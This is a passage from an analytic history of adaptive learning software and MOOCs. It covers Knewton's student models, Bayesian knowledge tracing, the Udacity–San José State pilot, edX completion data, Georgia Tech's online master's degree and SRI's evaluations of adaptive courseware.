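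IRT was designed for examinations and assumes that students' ability stays constant while they answer, but students in a course are supposed to improve. *T-SKIRT* (Ekanadham and Karklin, 2015) describes how Knewton researchers adapted the method. They let ability drift over time, so old answers count for less. In their final model, for a question of typical discrimination, an answer from 300 responses ago has half the discrimination of a new one. They also gave each student a separate ability for every concept and used the experts' prerequisite links to connect those abilities. A student who fails at fractions therefore gets a lower estimate for decimals before trying any.

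The model's formula penalizes any difference between a student's estimated abilities on two concepts linked as prerequisites. A link between fractions and decimals, for example, pulls the two estimates closer together, but the order in which the concepts must be learned has no effect on them.

Ekanadham and Karklin tested each addition by using students' earlier answers to predict their next ones. Their data were a sample from Knewton's partner products, in which 54.6 percent of answers were correct.

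| Method of prediction | Next answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Predict "right" if most of the student's earlier answers were right | 70.9% |
| IRT with one fixed ability per student | 72.0% |
| IRT with a separate ability for each concept | 73.6% |
| The same, with prerequisite links | 73.9% |
| IRT with one ability that changes over time | 74.2% |
| Abilities by concept, with links and change over time | 74.8% |

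The full model predicted about four more answers in a hundred correctly than the crude majority rule. Most of its gain over plain IRT came from students with mixed records, who are the hardest to predict. It did slightly worse than plain IRT for students who got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. A gain of that size may be useful to a system that makes millions of recommendations, but the model fell far short of identifying a student's strengths "down to the percentile", as Ferreira put it.

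### Three right answers in a row

Intelligent tutoring systems more often used Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). Richard Atkinson, whose computer tutors reached classrooms in the 1960s, first proposed the idea, and Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon fully developed it in the 1990s. BKT treats a skill as either known or not known and continually updates the probability that the student knows it.

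Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, list its four parameters for each skill. The numbers here are only an illustration:

- Starting knowledge, the chance that the student knows the skill before the first exercise: 0.30.
- Learning, the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up at each exercise: 0.10.
- Guess, the chance of a right answer without the skill: 0.20.
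- Slip, the chance of a wrong answer despite having the skill: 0.10.

If the student gets the first exercise right, either she knew the skill and didn't slip, with probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, or she lacked it and guessed, with probability 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The probability that she knew the skill is therefore now 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66. She may also have learned it from the exercise, so the program adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which gives 0.69. The program repeats both steps after every answer.

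| Right answer | Estimate before | After counting the answer | After the chance to learn | Chance of getting the next one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Third | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Designers usually set the mastery threshold at 0.95, so the program moves this student on to another skill after three right answers. A wrong answer on a fourth exercise would have lowered the estimate to 0.89.

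The software's decision depends heavily on the parameters. If the exercises were true-or-false questions with a guess rate of 0.50, the same three right answers would raise the estimate to only 0.81, and the student would keep practicing. The input data also follow conventions. The teaching slides *KT Learning Lab 1* explain that only the first attempt at each item counts, and that programs usually score a request for help as a wrong answer.

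Standard BKT also assumes that a student never forgets. Knewton tried to allow for forgetting. Its white paper gives the formula R = e^(−t/S), where R is the share of a memory that survives, t is the time since study and S is the strength of the memory. If S is ten days, 37 percent of the memory is left after ten days. The company used such curves to test the algorithms that guided students through a course.

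Student models typically assume that students learn from the exercises, but many newer systems put lectures between them, as Baker, Gowda and Salamin (2018) point out in *Modeling the Learning That Takes Place Between Online Assessments*. Leaving out the lectures is a more important omission for MOOCs. In the worked example, a student who watched an excellent video between the second and third questions would get the same estimates as one who watched nothing. Baker and colleagues built a variant of BKT to deal with this.

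### Picking the next item

Kuntz, Knewton's head of research, told the Hechinger Report that Amazon's recommendations aim to get a customer to buy the book, while Knewton's engine searched for the item that "maximizes the probability of you understanding the big things". This is a demanding standard because it requires knowing how much each item would help the student several lessons later.

Ekanadham's talk described a simpler rule. The engine avoided items that a student was almost certain to get right, because she already knew the material, and items she was almost certain to get wrong, because she probably wouldn't learn from them. Suppose a student's goal is to learn two-step equations by Friday, and her estimated chances of answering correctly are 0.95 on one-step equations, 0.55 on two-step equations and 0.05 on pairs of equations with two unknowns. Only the two-step equations remain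 under this rule.

A student's ability score can't determine which material on a topic to assign. The publisher may have a video, a worked example and thirty exercises on two-step equations, and the score is the same for all of them. Knewton claimed it could choose among them too. Kuntz said that some students might do better with a graph of the lines and others with the algebra. Davis said that the engine could find material that had consistently helped students with a particular difficulty and send it to the next student who had it. According to NYC Data Science Academy, Knewton also rated how engaging the content was, and counted an item as unengaging if students regularly took long breaks while using it. A long break might also mean that students were working the problem out on paper.

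Knewton's slides list "content factors", "learner factors" and "goal factors" as the sources of a recommendation but give no weights. The estimate of ability is the best-documented part of the engine, and this is not unique to Knewton. San Pedro and Baker, in *Knowledge Inference Models Used in Adaptive Learning*, note that large adaptive systems assess students' knowledge more often than any other student characteristic.

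### What counted as a data point

Kuntz's count of more than a million data points per student per semester came from the raw click stream. The software recorded each time a student scrolled back through a chapter, highlighted a line, asked for a hint, or switched from answer C to D after four seconds. Storing these records was the largest part of Knewton's bill for Amazon's computing services.

Knewton also used "data points" to mean properties of the learning content, such as its concepts, difficulty and format, as when it wrote in its white paper that it analyzed learning materials "based on thousands of data points". Education Next's *A River of Data* estimated that a student who spent three hours a day on screen would generate about 3,000 bits of click data a day, or 540,000 in a school year. A bit is the smallest unit of information, a single yes or no. Even if each of Knewton's data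 points held only one bit, a Knewton student would have produced almost twice that yearly total in one semester. The difference probably comes from what each side chose to log.

By Ferreira's own ranking, most of the million data points were of the kind easiest to collect. In July 2013 he published a list of the kinds of educational data, and eCampus News' *The 5 most important kinds of Big Data in higher education* (2013) quotes his view that user interaction data, such as page views and click rates, is the easiest to collect of the data that affect student outcomes. That October he told Berger (2013), in *Knewton CEO and Founder Jose Ferreira talking about Knewton's Big Step*, that data on what students actually know is "by far the hardest to get", because someone has to sort all the lessons and questions by concept and establish how difficult each question is. He said companies that have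 only click data believe they are getting a lot but are "not really getting a lot of data."

Knewton's published models of what students know used none of it. Each record in Wilson and colleagues lists the student, the question, whether the answer was correct, and its place in the order of the student's answers. Their Knewton sample, the same size as the one in *T-SKIRT*, held about 1 million responses from 6,300 students over roughly four months, or about 160 per student. Kuntz's figure is about 6,000 times as large.

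The two numbers count different things, so that ratio doesn't mean that Knewton threw away nearly all its data. A single question can produce dozens of clicks and movements but only one scored answer. The researchers had also trimmed the sample, keeping at most a student's last four answers to the same question and dropping anyone who had worked on fewer than five questions. Kuntz was describing a student who took a whole course on the platform, while the sample covered many kinds of products and included students with anywhere from 5 answers to about 3,200. Knewton also had other models. Kuntz spoke of "three dozen", including some for boredom and frustration that could have used click data.

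The sample covered 105,600 questions with fewer than ten answers each on average, which was little evidence for judging a question's difficulty, the estimate that mattered most. Knewton's full records would have held more answers per question, since this was a random sample of students. *Latent Skill Embedding for Personalized Lesson Sequence Recommendation* (Reddy, Labutov and Joachims, 2016), a separate study of two college science textbooks on the platform, used about 240 recorded interactions per student for one book and 380 for the other over five months. Those counts included finished lessons as well as first attempts at questions.

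The click data in Knewton's logs may have contained useful signals. Khajah and colleagues write that response times and hint use improve predictions, although most research has relied only on right and wrong answers. *Predicting Students' Future Success* describes a model that combined IRT with click data to predict answers on a later test. The model came third in the final ranking of a 2023 research competition.

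### Predicting an answer and choosing a lesson

Time reported in 2013 that Knewton wanted to forecast quiz results, final grades and SAT scores. These are predictions of what will happen if things go on as they are, but a tutor needs to know how the result would change if the student did one lesson rather than another.

A model that accurately predicts students' results may not show whether the software helped them. Suppose a hundred students get stuck on equations. The software sends the fifty weaker ones to a review of fractions and gives the fifty stronger ones more equations. Afterward, 40 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second pass a quiz. A model trained on these records will predict both groups' results very well. It will also associate the review with lower pass rates, even if the review raised the weaker group's rate from 30 percent to 40. The 30 percent can't be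 learned from the records because every weaker student got the review. Adding a million students assigned by the same rule would make the predictions more precise, but it still wouldn't reveal how the weaker students would have done without the review.

Knewton's researchers knew about this problem. Ekanadham and Karklin write that students' paths through the content are often highly correlated for teaching reasons, unlike in an ideal randomized trial. Reddy and colleagues found that instructors, chapter order and a recommender system had all shaped the paths in the textbook data, so the data partly reflected earlier recommendations.

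Their study also found that software could predict these students' answers about equally well without data on which lessons they had taken. Their full model represents each student as a set of skill levels that rise with every lesson, and rise more if the student already meets the lesson's prerequisites. They scored its predictions by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for chance to 1.0 for a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones. On the first textbook, the full model scored 0.811, a version that ignored lessons scored 0.818, and the one-parameter IRT model scored 0.812. On the second textbook, the scores were 0.785, 0.788 and 0.778, in the same order.

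The lessons may still have taught students something. Reddy and colleagues suspect that the cause was how similar the students' paths were. If nearly everyone reaches a question by the same route, the route can't explain why some get it right and others don't. Comparing several other data sets gave them some support for this, since information about prerequisites tended to help more where students' paths varied more.

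To examine how well the model could choose between lessons, the researchers used a larger set of records from the first textbook, covering 14,707 students. They found many cases in which two groups began with the same lesson and ended with the same test question but did different lessons in between. For each case, the model predicted which of the two paths would work better. The researchers then checked whether students who had happened to take that path passed more often than similar students who had taken the other. They generally did, and by a wider margin where the two paths' pass rates were far apart.

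This is better evidence for Knewton's central idea than any score for predicting answers, because it compares one sequence of lessons with another. But the comparison depends on how students were matched. Reddy and colleagues paired them by their recorded lessons and results, and state their assumption that this history captures everything that influenced which branch a student took. A teacher who sent her more diligent class down one branch could produce the same result even if the lessons made no difference, unless the records already reflected that diligence. The method can also rank only sequences that enough students had already followed.

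Classic BKT can't determine whether students should alternate between two skills or finish practicing one before starting the other. Khajah and colleagues cite psychological research in which students who alternated did better. BKT splits each student's record into a separate list for each skill and drops the order between them. If a student who alternated and a student who practiced in blocks give the same answers, their lists are identical, so adding more students' data doesn't help.

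## 2013 to 2019: MOOCs tested on ordinary students

The people who took Stanford's courses online in 2011 had little at stake, because they earned no credit. In January 2013 Udacity and San José State University, a public university in California, began a pilot in which students could earn credit toward a degree. It opened with entry-level math (a remedial course), college algebra and elementary statistics. According to the university's launch statement, *SJSU and Udacity Partnership*, the partners chose subjects that nearly every student has to complete.

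The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for a study of the pilot. Phil Hill, a consultant who blogs at e-Literate, quotes the project's description in *SJSU releases NSF-funded research report on Udacity pilot* (Hill, 2013). According to the description, MOOCs worked better for "highly self-motivated individuals" and offered almost no human mentoring, so the pilot added people to the software to try to reach a much broader group of students.

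### Three courses for credit

Campus Technology's *SJSU MOOC Study Reveals Achievement Gains but Low Retention Rates* (2013) reports that San José State capped each spring class at 100 students. In the NSF study, *SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project*, Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues (2013) counted 274 students and analyzed 213, leaving out those who withdrew, never took part or took more than one course. The 213 included 98 San José State students, 44 students from a Bay Area high school where about four in five pupils were economically disadvantaged, and 71 people who had signed up from outside, more than half of them 25 or older. All 47 San José State students in entry-level math had failed it before.

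These students had far more help than an ordinary MOOC offers. San José State professors developed the courses with Udacity and held office hours by video. Udacity hired staff to answer questions by online chat, and mentors telephoned students who were falling behind. Much of this help went unused. One instructor had only one student book office hours all semester. Another received only one question about the subject itself, as students mostly wrote about course requirements and technical problems. Many students did not know the chat staff existed. The chat staff estimated that early in the semester about half the words they typed went to five students.

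The high school pupils struggled most. Many had no computer at home, and they studied together with no instructor in the room until the school assigned someone to the sessions.

The university's provost, Ellen Junn, published the results in August, after a second round of courses over the summer. The table, from *SJSU Plus* (Junn, 2013), shows the percentage of students who earned a C or better. The campus figures are averages over six semesters.

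| Course | On campus | Online, spring 2013 | Online, summer 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level math | 45.5 | 23.8 | 29.8 |
| College algebra | 64.7 | 25.4 | 72.6 |
| Elementary statistics | 76.3 | 50.5 | 83.0 |
| Introduction to programming | 67.6 | not offered | 70.4 |
| General psychology | 83.0 | not offered | 67.3 |

After the spring results, the university announced in July that it would pause the courses for the fall. Junn argued that the comparison with campus classes was unfair, partly because the university's own students in the spring math courses had already failed the campus versions. That doesn't explain the gap in entry-level math, because the campus students in the comparison had failed once too. Firmin and colleagues list campus pass rates for students repeating the course in six spring semesters from 2004 to 2009. The rates run from 34 to 54 percent and average 45.5 percent,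 which matches Junn's campus figure exactly. Of the university's own students who took the course online, 30 percent passed.

Of the 35 San José State students who took the statistics course online, 54 percent passed, compared with 75 percent in the campus classes that same spring. The online group was small and students were not assigned at random, but the gap is large.

Woodhead, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *An Examination of the Outcomes of a Brief and Innovative Partnership*, compared the Udacity versions of statistics and psychology with campus classes and with online courses that San José State had redesigned. Students did worse in the first Udacity offerings than in either alternative. The redesigned online courses and the campus classes had similar pass rates, so online teaching itself probably did not cause the weaker Udacity results.

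### Why the summer results are weak evidence

The summer figures look like a quick recovery. When they came out, e-Literate recalled Thrun's earlier hint that Udacity was getting close to a "magic formula" for cheap, high-quality education. According to Thrun's *Update on our SJSU Plus Summer Pilot* (2013), Udacity used the spring data to find out which material worked, rewrote a good fraction of it, and added hints to the hard exercises. It also hired more support staff and warned students earlier when they fell behind. The professors, who had spent the spring preparing material, now had more time for students.

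But the students had changed as well. In the spring the partners had recruited at high schools in low-income areas. In the summer they let anyone enroll, and 2,091 people did. Of these, 71 percent lived in other states or abroad, and only 11 percent were California State University students. Fifty-three percent already held a degree, including 16 percent with a master's and 4 percent with a doctorate. Thrun told the Los Angeles Times that the make-up of the student body was a big factor in the difference (*San Jose State online experiment sees better results*, 2013).

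Hill (2013), in *SJSU Plus Udacity Pilots*, objected to comparing the three groups. His alternative headline was that San José State and Udacity had solved the problem of college graduates being able to pass remedial math. He thought the only useful comparison would be among the university system's own students in the spring, in the summer and on campus. Neither partner included that comparison in its August announcement. Udacity's description of the spring group was also unreliable. Thrun wrote that about half were high school pupils and half were San José State students, which does not match the NSF study's count.

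Withdrawals make the rise in pass rates look even bigger. The share of students who stayed in their courses fell from 83 percent in the spring to 60 percent in the summer, while in similar classes on campus it had been at least 94.3 percent. Junn said the share fell because the university had become more flexible with students who wanted to drop out. Hill pointed out that pass rates normally exclude students who drop a course, so easier withdrawal raises the rate even if nobody learns more.

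For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that every course kept students at the overall rate and that the pass rates count only those who stayed. Out of every 100 students who started entry-level math, about 20 would have passed in the spring and 18 in the summer, so the improvement disappears. In statistics the number would rise from 42 to 50, a much smaller gain than in the table. In algebra it would still double, from 21 to 44, and the better material and the doctorates may each have contributed to that.

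### What predicted passing

Firmin and colleagues tested 18 possible predictors of passing in the spring courses, including students' backgrounds and their use of support. Measures of effort were the strongest predictors. Of the students who handed in at least the median number of problem sets, 56 percent passed, compared with 10 percent of those who handed in fewer. Each additional set also raised the chance of passing by more than the one before. In the model for all students, a fourth problem set raised it by 1.6 percentage points and a fifteenth by 6.6.

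Use of the support services did not predict success once the model controlled for effort. Considered alone, early contact looked helpful, since 45 percent of students who had been in touch with support staff by the fifth week passed, compared with 25 percent of the others. But among students from outside the university, those to whom the staff typed the most were less likely to pass. Firmin and colleagues suspect that the students furthest behind asked for the most help. If so, the support may have helped in ways the records don't show, a problem that also arises with the records of adaptive software.

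The finding about effort needs similar care, because students who understand algebra find it easier to hand in algebra problems. The number of problem sets a student submitted therefore partly measures her preparation, and the study cannot establish that a struggling student would have passed if someone had made her do all of them. The way the courses ran gives that idea some support. Statistics students had compulsory, graded work due every week, and on average they completed more than half of their problems. Students in the two math courses, where deadlines were looser, completed less than a quarter. The chat staff thought the loose deadlines hurt more than they helped.

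Udacity's records could have shown which students were slipping while there was still time to reach them, but the researchers waited several months to get the records in a form their statistical software could read. Most did not arrive until the end of the semester, and correcting them took many more weeks.

### Thrun changes course

In August 2013 Thrun defended the pilot, conceding that "we still aren't there" but arguing that few ideas work on the first try. By November he had given up on the plan. *Fast Company* published a long profile of him on November 14, according to Hack Education's *Thrun as Saint* (2013), a critical response from the same day. An excerpt reprinted by Longreads (2013) quotes him as saying "We have a lousy product." It reports that 1.6 million people had signed up for Udacity's courses but that fewer than 10 percent of students finished. Because some of those who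 finished had failed, the reporter estimated that only about 5 percent of students had learned the subject.

*Leading Architect of 'MOOCs' Calls for Changing Their Focus* (Cavanagh, 2013) quotes Thrun as saying that he had wanted to give people a profound education, "but the data was at odds with this idea". Udacity would now charge for classes, replace academic subjects with vocational ones and develop training courses with companies. Thrun called this "the biggest shift in the history of the company", according to Higher Ed Dive. By April 2014 the skills classes themselves were free, under what Lashinsky (2014) called a "freemium" model in *In conversation with*, an interview for *Fortune*.

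People often quote Thrun's "lousy product" remark as a confession that MOOCs do not work. It was a striking remark from the founder of a MOOC company, twenty months after *Wired* reported his vision of a future with Udacity degrees and ten surviving universities. But Thrun was also introducing a new line of business, and a poor verdict on the old one helped to explain the change. His evidence was also narrower than the headline, because a completion rate among people who enrolled for free does not measure how well a course teaches, as later MOOC researchers argued at length.

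San José was the harder case for Thrun because those students needed the credit. He described them to *Fast Company* as "students from difficult neighborhoods". The magazine wrote that to Thrun the results "were not a failure; they were clarifying", a sentence that Hapgood's *Thrun Enters Burgeoning Sieve Market* (2013) quotes with scorn. Three months earlier, Thrun had written that a key objective of the pilot was to reach students whom higher education had left out. So Udacity had changed whom it meant to teach. San José State had planned to resume the courses in January 2014, but when a reporter asked whether Udacity would still be involved, a spokesperson replied, "Good question for Udacity", according to Downes.ca.

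### Six years of Harvard and MIT courses

The San José pilot involved a few hundred students and then about two thousand. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analyzed a far larger dataset, covering every course that Harvard and MIT had offered up to May 2018 on edX, the MOOC platform they founded in May 2012. The dataset included 565 runs of 261 courses, with 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people.

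On average, 52 percent of the people who registered for a course never opened it, about a quarter looked at half or more of the chapters, and 5 percent earned a certificate.

Most people did not come back for another course the next year. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38 percent registered again the following year. The share fell to 27, 23 and then 12 percent for the next three groups. For people who joined in 2016–17, the article's text gives 7 percent, but its supplementary table gives 10 percent, which matches the table's counts of 53,030 returning out of 531,213. Either figure is the lowest of the five groups. The number of new learners peaked at 1.1 million in 2015–16 and was about half that in each of the next two years.

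These figures cover only two universities. Hill (2019) notes in *MOOCs in Decline* that the platforms made up for such declines by signing up more universities. A platform's total audience could therefore keep growing while each university's audience shrank.

Most of the growth came from rich countries. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente sorted registrants by their country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. They overstate the pattern when they write that nearly all the growth came from the most affluent countries. In their table, countries in the top category supplied about 62 percent of the registrations added between 2012–13 and the peak in 2015–16. They supplied about 74 percent of the growth in certificates, which peaked a year earlier. In 2017–18, countries in the second-lowest category, "medium" development, accounted for 23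 percent of registrations but only 14 percent of certificates. People in the least developed countries earned 298 of that year's nearly 21,000 certificates.

Koller had called Coursera's business model a "blue ocean strategy", one that finds customers nobody else is serving. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente conclude that too few of these customers ever appeared. MOOCs mainly supplemented the education of people who were already well educated.

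### Did they mean to finish?

Critics of MOOCs commonly pointed to low completion rates, and defenders usually reply that completion is the wrong measure. Signing up is free and takes a minute, so some people enroll for a single lecture or out of curiosity, and some forget about the course. A reader who commented on Hill's post about the edX data said he had joined only to download the course materials and read them later, which was "good enough" for him.

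David Joyner, who directs Georgia Tech's online master's program in computer science, argues in *Meet Me in the Middle* (2022) that universities with high completion rates usually get them by turning most applicants away, and that tuition and moving costs deter less committed students. MOOCs remove these barriers, so they attract many people with little commitment, and commitment is among the best predictors of finishing anything.

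The edX data allow a test because Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente also report completion for two groups more likely to be serious: learners who said in a survey that they intended to complete the course, and learners who paid for a verified certificate. In the table, "all participants" already excludes people who never opened the course, and completing means reaching the passing grade.

| Year | All participants | Said they intended to finish | Paid |
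|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% |

The reply is right about a large part of the problem. In 2017–18, people who paid were about fifteen times as likely to finish as all participants. A change in who received certificates also explains some of the fall in the first column. In 2013–14 most certificates went to people who had not paid, and 4.7 percent of nonpayers finished. By 2017–18 the number of certificates almost matched the number of payers who finished, and only 1 percent of nonpayers finished. Free learners then had little reason to take the final test, so their low completion rate in the later years is weak evidence of how well the courses taught.

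The reply doesn't explain the low completion rates in the other two columns. Roughly five out of six people who said they meant to finish did not. Saying so on a survey takes little effort, but people who answer surveys are probably keener than most. In most years, fewer than half of the payers finished, even with money at stake. Neither group improved steadily. The share of intending students who finished rose after the first year and then fell slightly every year, while the payers' rate rose and then fell. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente point out that over the same period the universities invested in course design and in research on learning, including experiments on learners.

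These courses were of some use. Harvard and MIT learners passed a course about 293,000 times in the five years covered by the table, mostly without paying, and few universities teach on that scale. But even the best figures here describe well-motivated people, usually from rich countries, so they are not evidence that an ordinary student could finish a MOOC without other support.

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente thought the platforms would have to compete on price for people who already had degrees, through online master's programs such as a $22,000 MBA from the University of Illinois. They also warned that online courses that worked well for a wide range of students might cost about as much as good teaching on campus, because the supports with the best evidence behind them, such as advisers, tutors and peer groups, involve people.

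### Georgia Tech's online master's degree

One of the clearest successes of the period also began with Udacity. In September 2012 Thrun and Zvi Galil, the dean of computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a public university in Atlanta, discussed a master's degree in computer science that would use MOOC technology. According to *Master's at Scale* (Joyner and Isbell, 2019), they first imagined a total price of $1,000. The faculty voted for the plan three to one, and the university opened the program in January 2014.

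Galil, the dean, puts the cost of each of the first five courses in Georgia Tech's online master's program at about $300,000 in *OMSCS* (2020). AT&T gave $4 million. Students paid about $7,000 for the whole degree, as Georgia Tech's *Institute Celebrates First Graduates of Online Master's Program in Computer Science* (2015) reported when the first 20 finished. That was seven times the price first proposed, but less than the $40,000 Galil gives for a campus program at a public university or the $70,000 or more he gives for a private one.

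The program grew from 380 students at its launch to 8,662 in spring 2019. By April 2024 it had more than 10,000 graduates, according to Georgia Tech's *2024 OMSCS Annual Report* (2025). The university has since copied the model, and its *Open edX Conference 2025* (2025) reports more than 26,000 students in three online master's programs. In October 2026 the state's Board of Regents approved another, in artificial intelligence (Georgia Tech, 2026).

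Education Next's *1,700 Students Begin a Computer-Science Master's Degree Through Georgia Tech's Online Program* reports that outside researchers found demand for the online degree came mainly from people who would not otherwise have pursued a master's. Applications to the campus program rose after the cheaper online one opened, so the online degree did not reduce demand for it. In this case, MOOC technology reached people whom existing programs had missed, although they all needed a bachelor's degree to get in.

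Georgia Tech's online students also finished far more often than MOOC learners. By summer 2021, 68 percent of all students who had ever started were still enrolled or had graduated, and 71 to 76 percent of course enrollments ended in completion, depending on which grades count as completing. The 68 percent somewhat overstates retention because it includes beginners who had not yet had time to leave. Among the groups that started between 2014 and spring 2019, 37 to 45 percent had dropped out. In 2020–21, Georgia Tech taught 35 courses both online and on campus in the same semester. Students withdrew more often online in every one of them, at an average rate of 14.4 percent, compared with 5.7 percent on campus.

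Joyner warns against reading much into that gap, because the two programs admit students so differently. They have the same minimum requirements, but the campus has few places, while the online program takes everyone who qualifies. In 2018–19 the online program admitted 82.5 percent of applicants and the campus admitted 13.2 percent. The online program screens students after admission, by requiring a B or better in two foundation courses in the first year. Of the students who met this requirement, 84.5 percent had graduated or were still enrolled in 2021. The students' backgrounds therefore explain much of the high overall rate. They are more like the summer group at San José, most of whom already had degrees, than the high school pupils in the spring.

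The evidence on learning is weaker. Galil and Joyner cite research from within the program in which online students matched or beat campus students on the same assessments. That is encouraging, but the research comes from people who run the program, and students who had withdrawn were not tested.

Georgia Tech kept nearly everything from an ordinary degree except the classroom. Tenure-track professors developed 28 of the first 30 courses. Online classes have the same schedule, assignments and grading standards as campus classes, according to Georgia Tech's *Learning at Scale* (2024). Students face firm deadlines, and the university can dismiss them for poor grades. Graduates receive the same degree as campus students, with no mention that they earned it online, as Education Next's *Georgia Tech's Online Master's Degree Program in Computer Science Costs About $7,000* notes. Joyner tells other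 universities that "the transition to scale isn't nearly as seismic as we expect" and advises them to start from what they do in person and change as little as possible.

The program also kept human graders, and Joyner reports that students' grades depend largely on the open-ended work they mark. In the first year, the graders were campus students working as teaching assistants, but enrollment soon outgrew the number available. The university then advertised among the online students, and Galil was astonished by how many applied. Most had full-time jobs in computing and worked for modest pay, and some continued after graduating. In spring 2019 the program had 282 teaching assistants, about one for every 31 students.

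## 2013 to 2020: trials of adaptive software

Completion rates show who stayed in a course, but finding out whether those students learned more than they would have in an ordinary class takes a comparison group. In 2013 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation began paying for the largest set of such comparisons for adaptive software. The foundation wanted the market for the software to grow, and had said that March that adaptive learning, done well, could "dramatically improve student outcomes". It gave the evaluation to SRI Education, part of the nonprofit research institute SRI International, whose findings were much more cautious than that claim.

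### Fourteen colleges

The foundation gave $100,000 each to 14 colleges, four of them two-year colleges, to try adaptive courseware, software that contains a whole course's content and exercises. The colleges chose products from Knewton, Pearson, McGraw-Hill and others. According to Inside Higher Ed, the colleges used these products in 23 remedial and introductory courses between summer 2013 and winter 2015, with more than 280 instructors and over 19,500 students.

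SRI ran quasi-experiments, which compare groups that were not randomly assigned and check or adjust for their initial differences. *Lessons Learned From Early Implementations of Adaptive Courseware* (Yarnall, Means and Wetzel, 2016) reports results that vary with the measure. Of the fifteen data sets good enough for a comparison of grades, four showed slightly higher grades for students using the software and eleven showed no discernible difference. In the sixteen data sets that allowed a comparison of completion, the software did not change a student's odds of finishing. In seven cases, students with and without the software took a common test, and the average effect was "modest but significantly positive", according to the findings reproduced in *SRI Study*, Tony's post on a City University of New York blog.

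The seven common tests are probably the best of this evidence. Grades depend on who marks the work, and an instructor who grades on a curve will give about the same marks even if the whole class has learned more. The eleven grade comparisons in which SRI could not tell the difference from chance are therefore weak evidence that the software did nothing. However, a college that could organize a common test may also have been better at running the course.

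Students liked the software much more in remedial courses than in introductory ones. Ninety-five percent of the remedial students thought they had learned more, compared with 35 percent in the introductory courses. Costs mostly rose in the first term, partly because of instructor training, then fell in seven of the ten courses with later figures. Fewer than half of the instructors planned to keep using the software.

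### Why so much of the data was unusable

Barbara Means, who co-wrote the report, told The Hechinger Report that many colleges weren't prepared to measure learning in a way that would stand up to academic scrutiny. To measure what students learned in a course, an evaluator needs to know what they knew before it started. If one class begins stronger, its higher grades are weak evidence that the software worked.

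Comparisons between semesters caused particular trouble. Spring classes tend to be weaker because many of their students are repeating a course they failed in the fall. If a college taught the old version in the fall and the adaptive version in the spring, the software would look worse than it was, and in the reverse order it would look better. Several colleges could not supply data on outcomes or costs that met SRI's criteria, and the two-year colleges had the most difficulty. Some instructors reported that they could not get students to use the courseware often enough to benefit.

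Results varied even where the data were good. *How Can Technology Impact Outcomes in Introductory College Courses?* (Peters, 2016), an article by a member of the SRI team, notes that the same product at the same college sometimes produced different results in different terms. e-Literate's *SRI's Study on Gates Personalized Learning Grants Is Out* argues that, because of such variation, a study this broad can hide real local benefits in noise, so it would be a mistake to conclude that adaptive learning doesn't help much. The post finds "no conclusive wins" in the report but suggests that the software may be useful in some situations, such as remedial math at two-year colleges.

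### What else changed in the classroom

Many of the colleges changed more than the software. According to SRI's *Can Adaptive Courseware Technology Positively Impact Student Learning Outcomes?*, some replaced lectures with blended teaching, which is partly online and partly in class, when they introduced adaptive software. Others added the software to courses that were already online or blended. SRI reported a gain on tests for the courses that had moved away from lectures.

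Such a gain does not show that adapting the lessons helped. If students who used to hear three hours of lectures a week now spend two of those hours answering questions online and the third going over their mistakes with the instructor, their scores could rise because of the extra practice, the immediate marking or the better use of the instructor's time. The same exercises in a fixed order might have worked just as well. A test of adaptivity needs two groups taking the same kind of course, one with software that adapts and one with software that doesn't. Comparing blended courses with and without adaptive software would have come closer to this, but Inside Higher Ed reported that the colleges had not supplied enough data.

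Eau, Hoodin and Musaddiq's *Testing the Effects of Adaptive Learning Courseware on Student Performance* describes a cleaner test from 2018, also with Gates funding. One instructor taught nine sections of introductory economics at a large public university, with 1,330 students enrolled. All nine sections used the same McGraw-Hill homework platform. For the homework due before each lecture, the researchers turned on the platform's adaptive feature in five randomly chosen sections and left it off in the other four. With the feature on, students answered a question and said how confident they were. If they were wrong or unsure, the program offered them remedial material and then similar questions.

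Students took a standardized 30-question economics test at the start and end of the course. The researchers measured how much of the initial shortfall from a perfect score each student made up. The average was 28 percent, and the adaptive feature added about 4 percentage points, or 0.16 standard deviations. Since students began with about 11 right answers, the feature added less than one right answer out of 30. That is still a respectable gain for homework that counted for only 5 percent of the grade.

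The benefit went mainly to students who already knew more economics than average, and especially to the women among them. Men in the bottom quarter were less likely to pass with the feature on, although that result could be due to chance. Many people had hoped that adaptive software would instead help students who were behind.

Nine sections is also a small sample for an experiment of this kind. The analysis excludes students who withdrew and adjusts for how many homework assignments each student completed, which the adaptive feature could have affected. Even so, the experiment comes closer than any of SRI's comparisons to measuring the effect of the adaptation.

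### Larger averages

SRI had found much bigger effects in an earlier review of the foundation's investments. *Lessons from Five Years of Funding Digital Courseware* (Means, Peters and Zheng, 2014) covered 12 projects and 137 courses, which accounted for about 90 percent of the foundation's spending on college courseware in that period. Across the 62 uses of the courseware that had learning results, the average effect was 0.47 SD, about a quarter of Bloom's two sigma and enough to move a median student to the 68th percentile.

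Two projects produced nearly all of this gain, and the effects of the other four were statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of the two, Changing the Equation, redesigned remedial math at community colleges around mastery learning, using programs such as ALEKS, an adaptive math tutor sold by McGraw-Hill. Its average effect was 0.89 SD. In 29 of 34 redesigned courses, students who finished learned significantly more than those who had finished the old version. But in many of these courses, a smaller share of students finished within one semester. A stricter course can lose weaker students, which raises the average score of those who remain.

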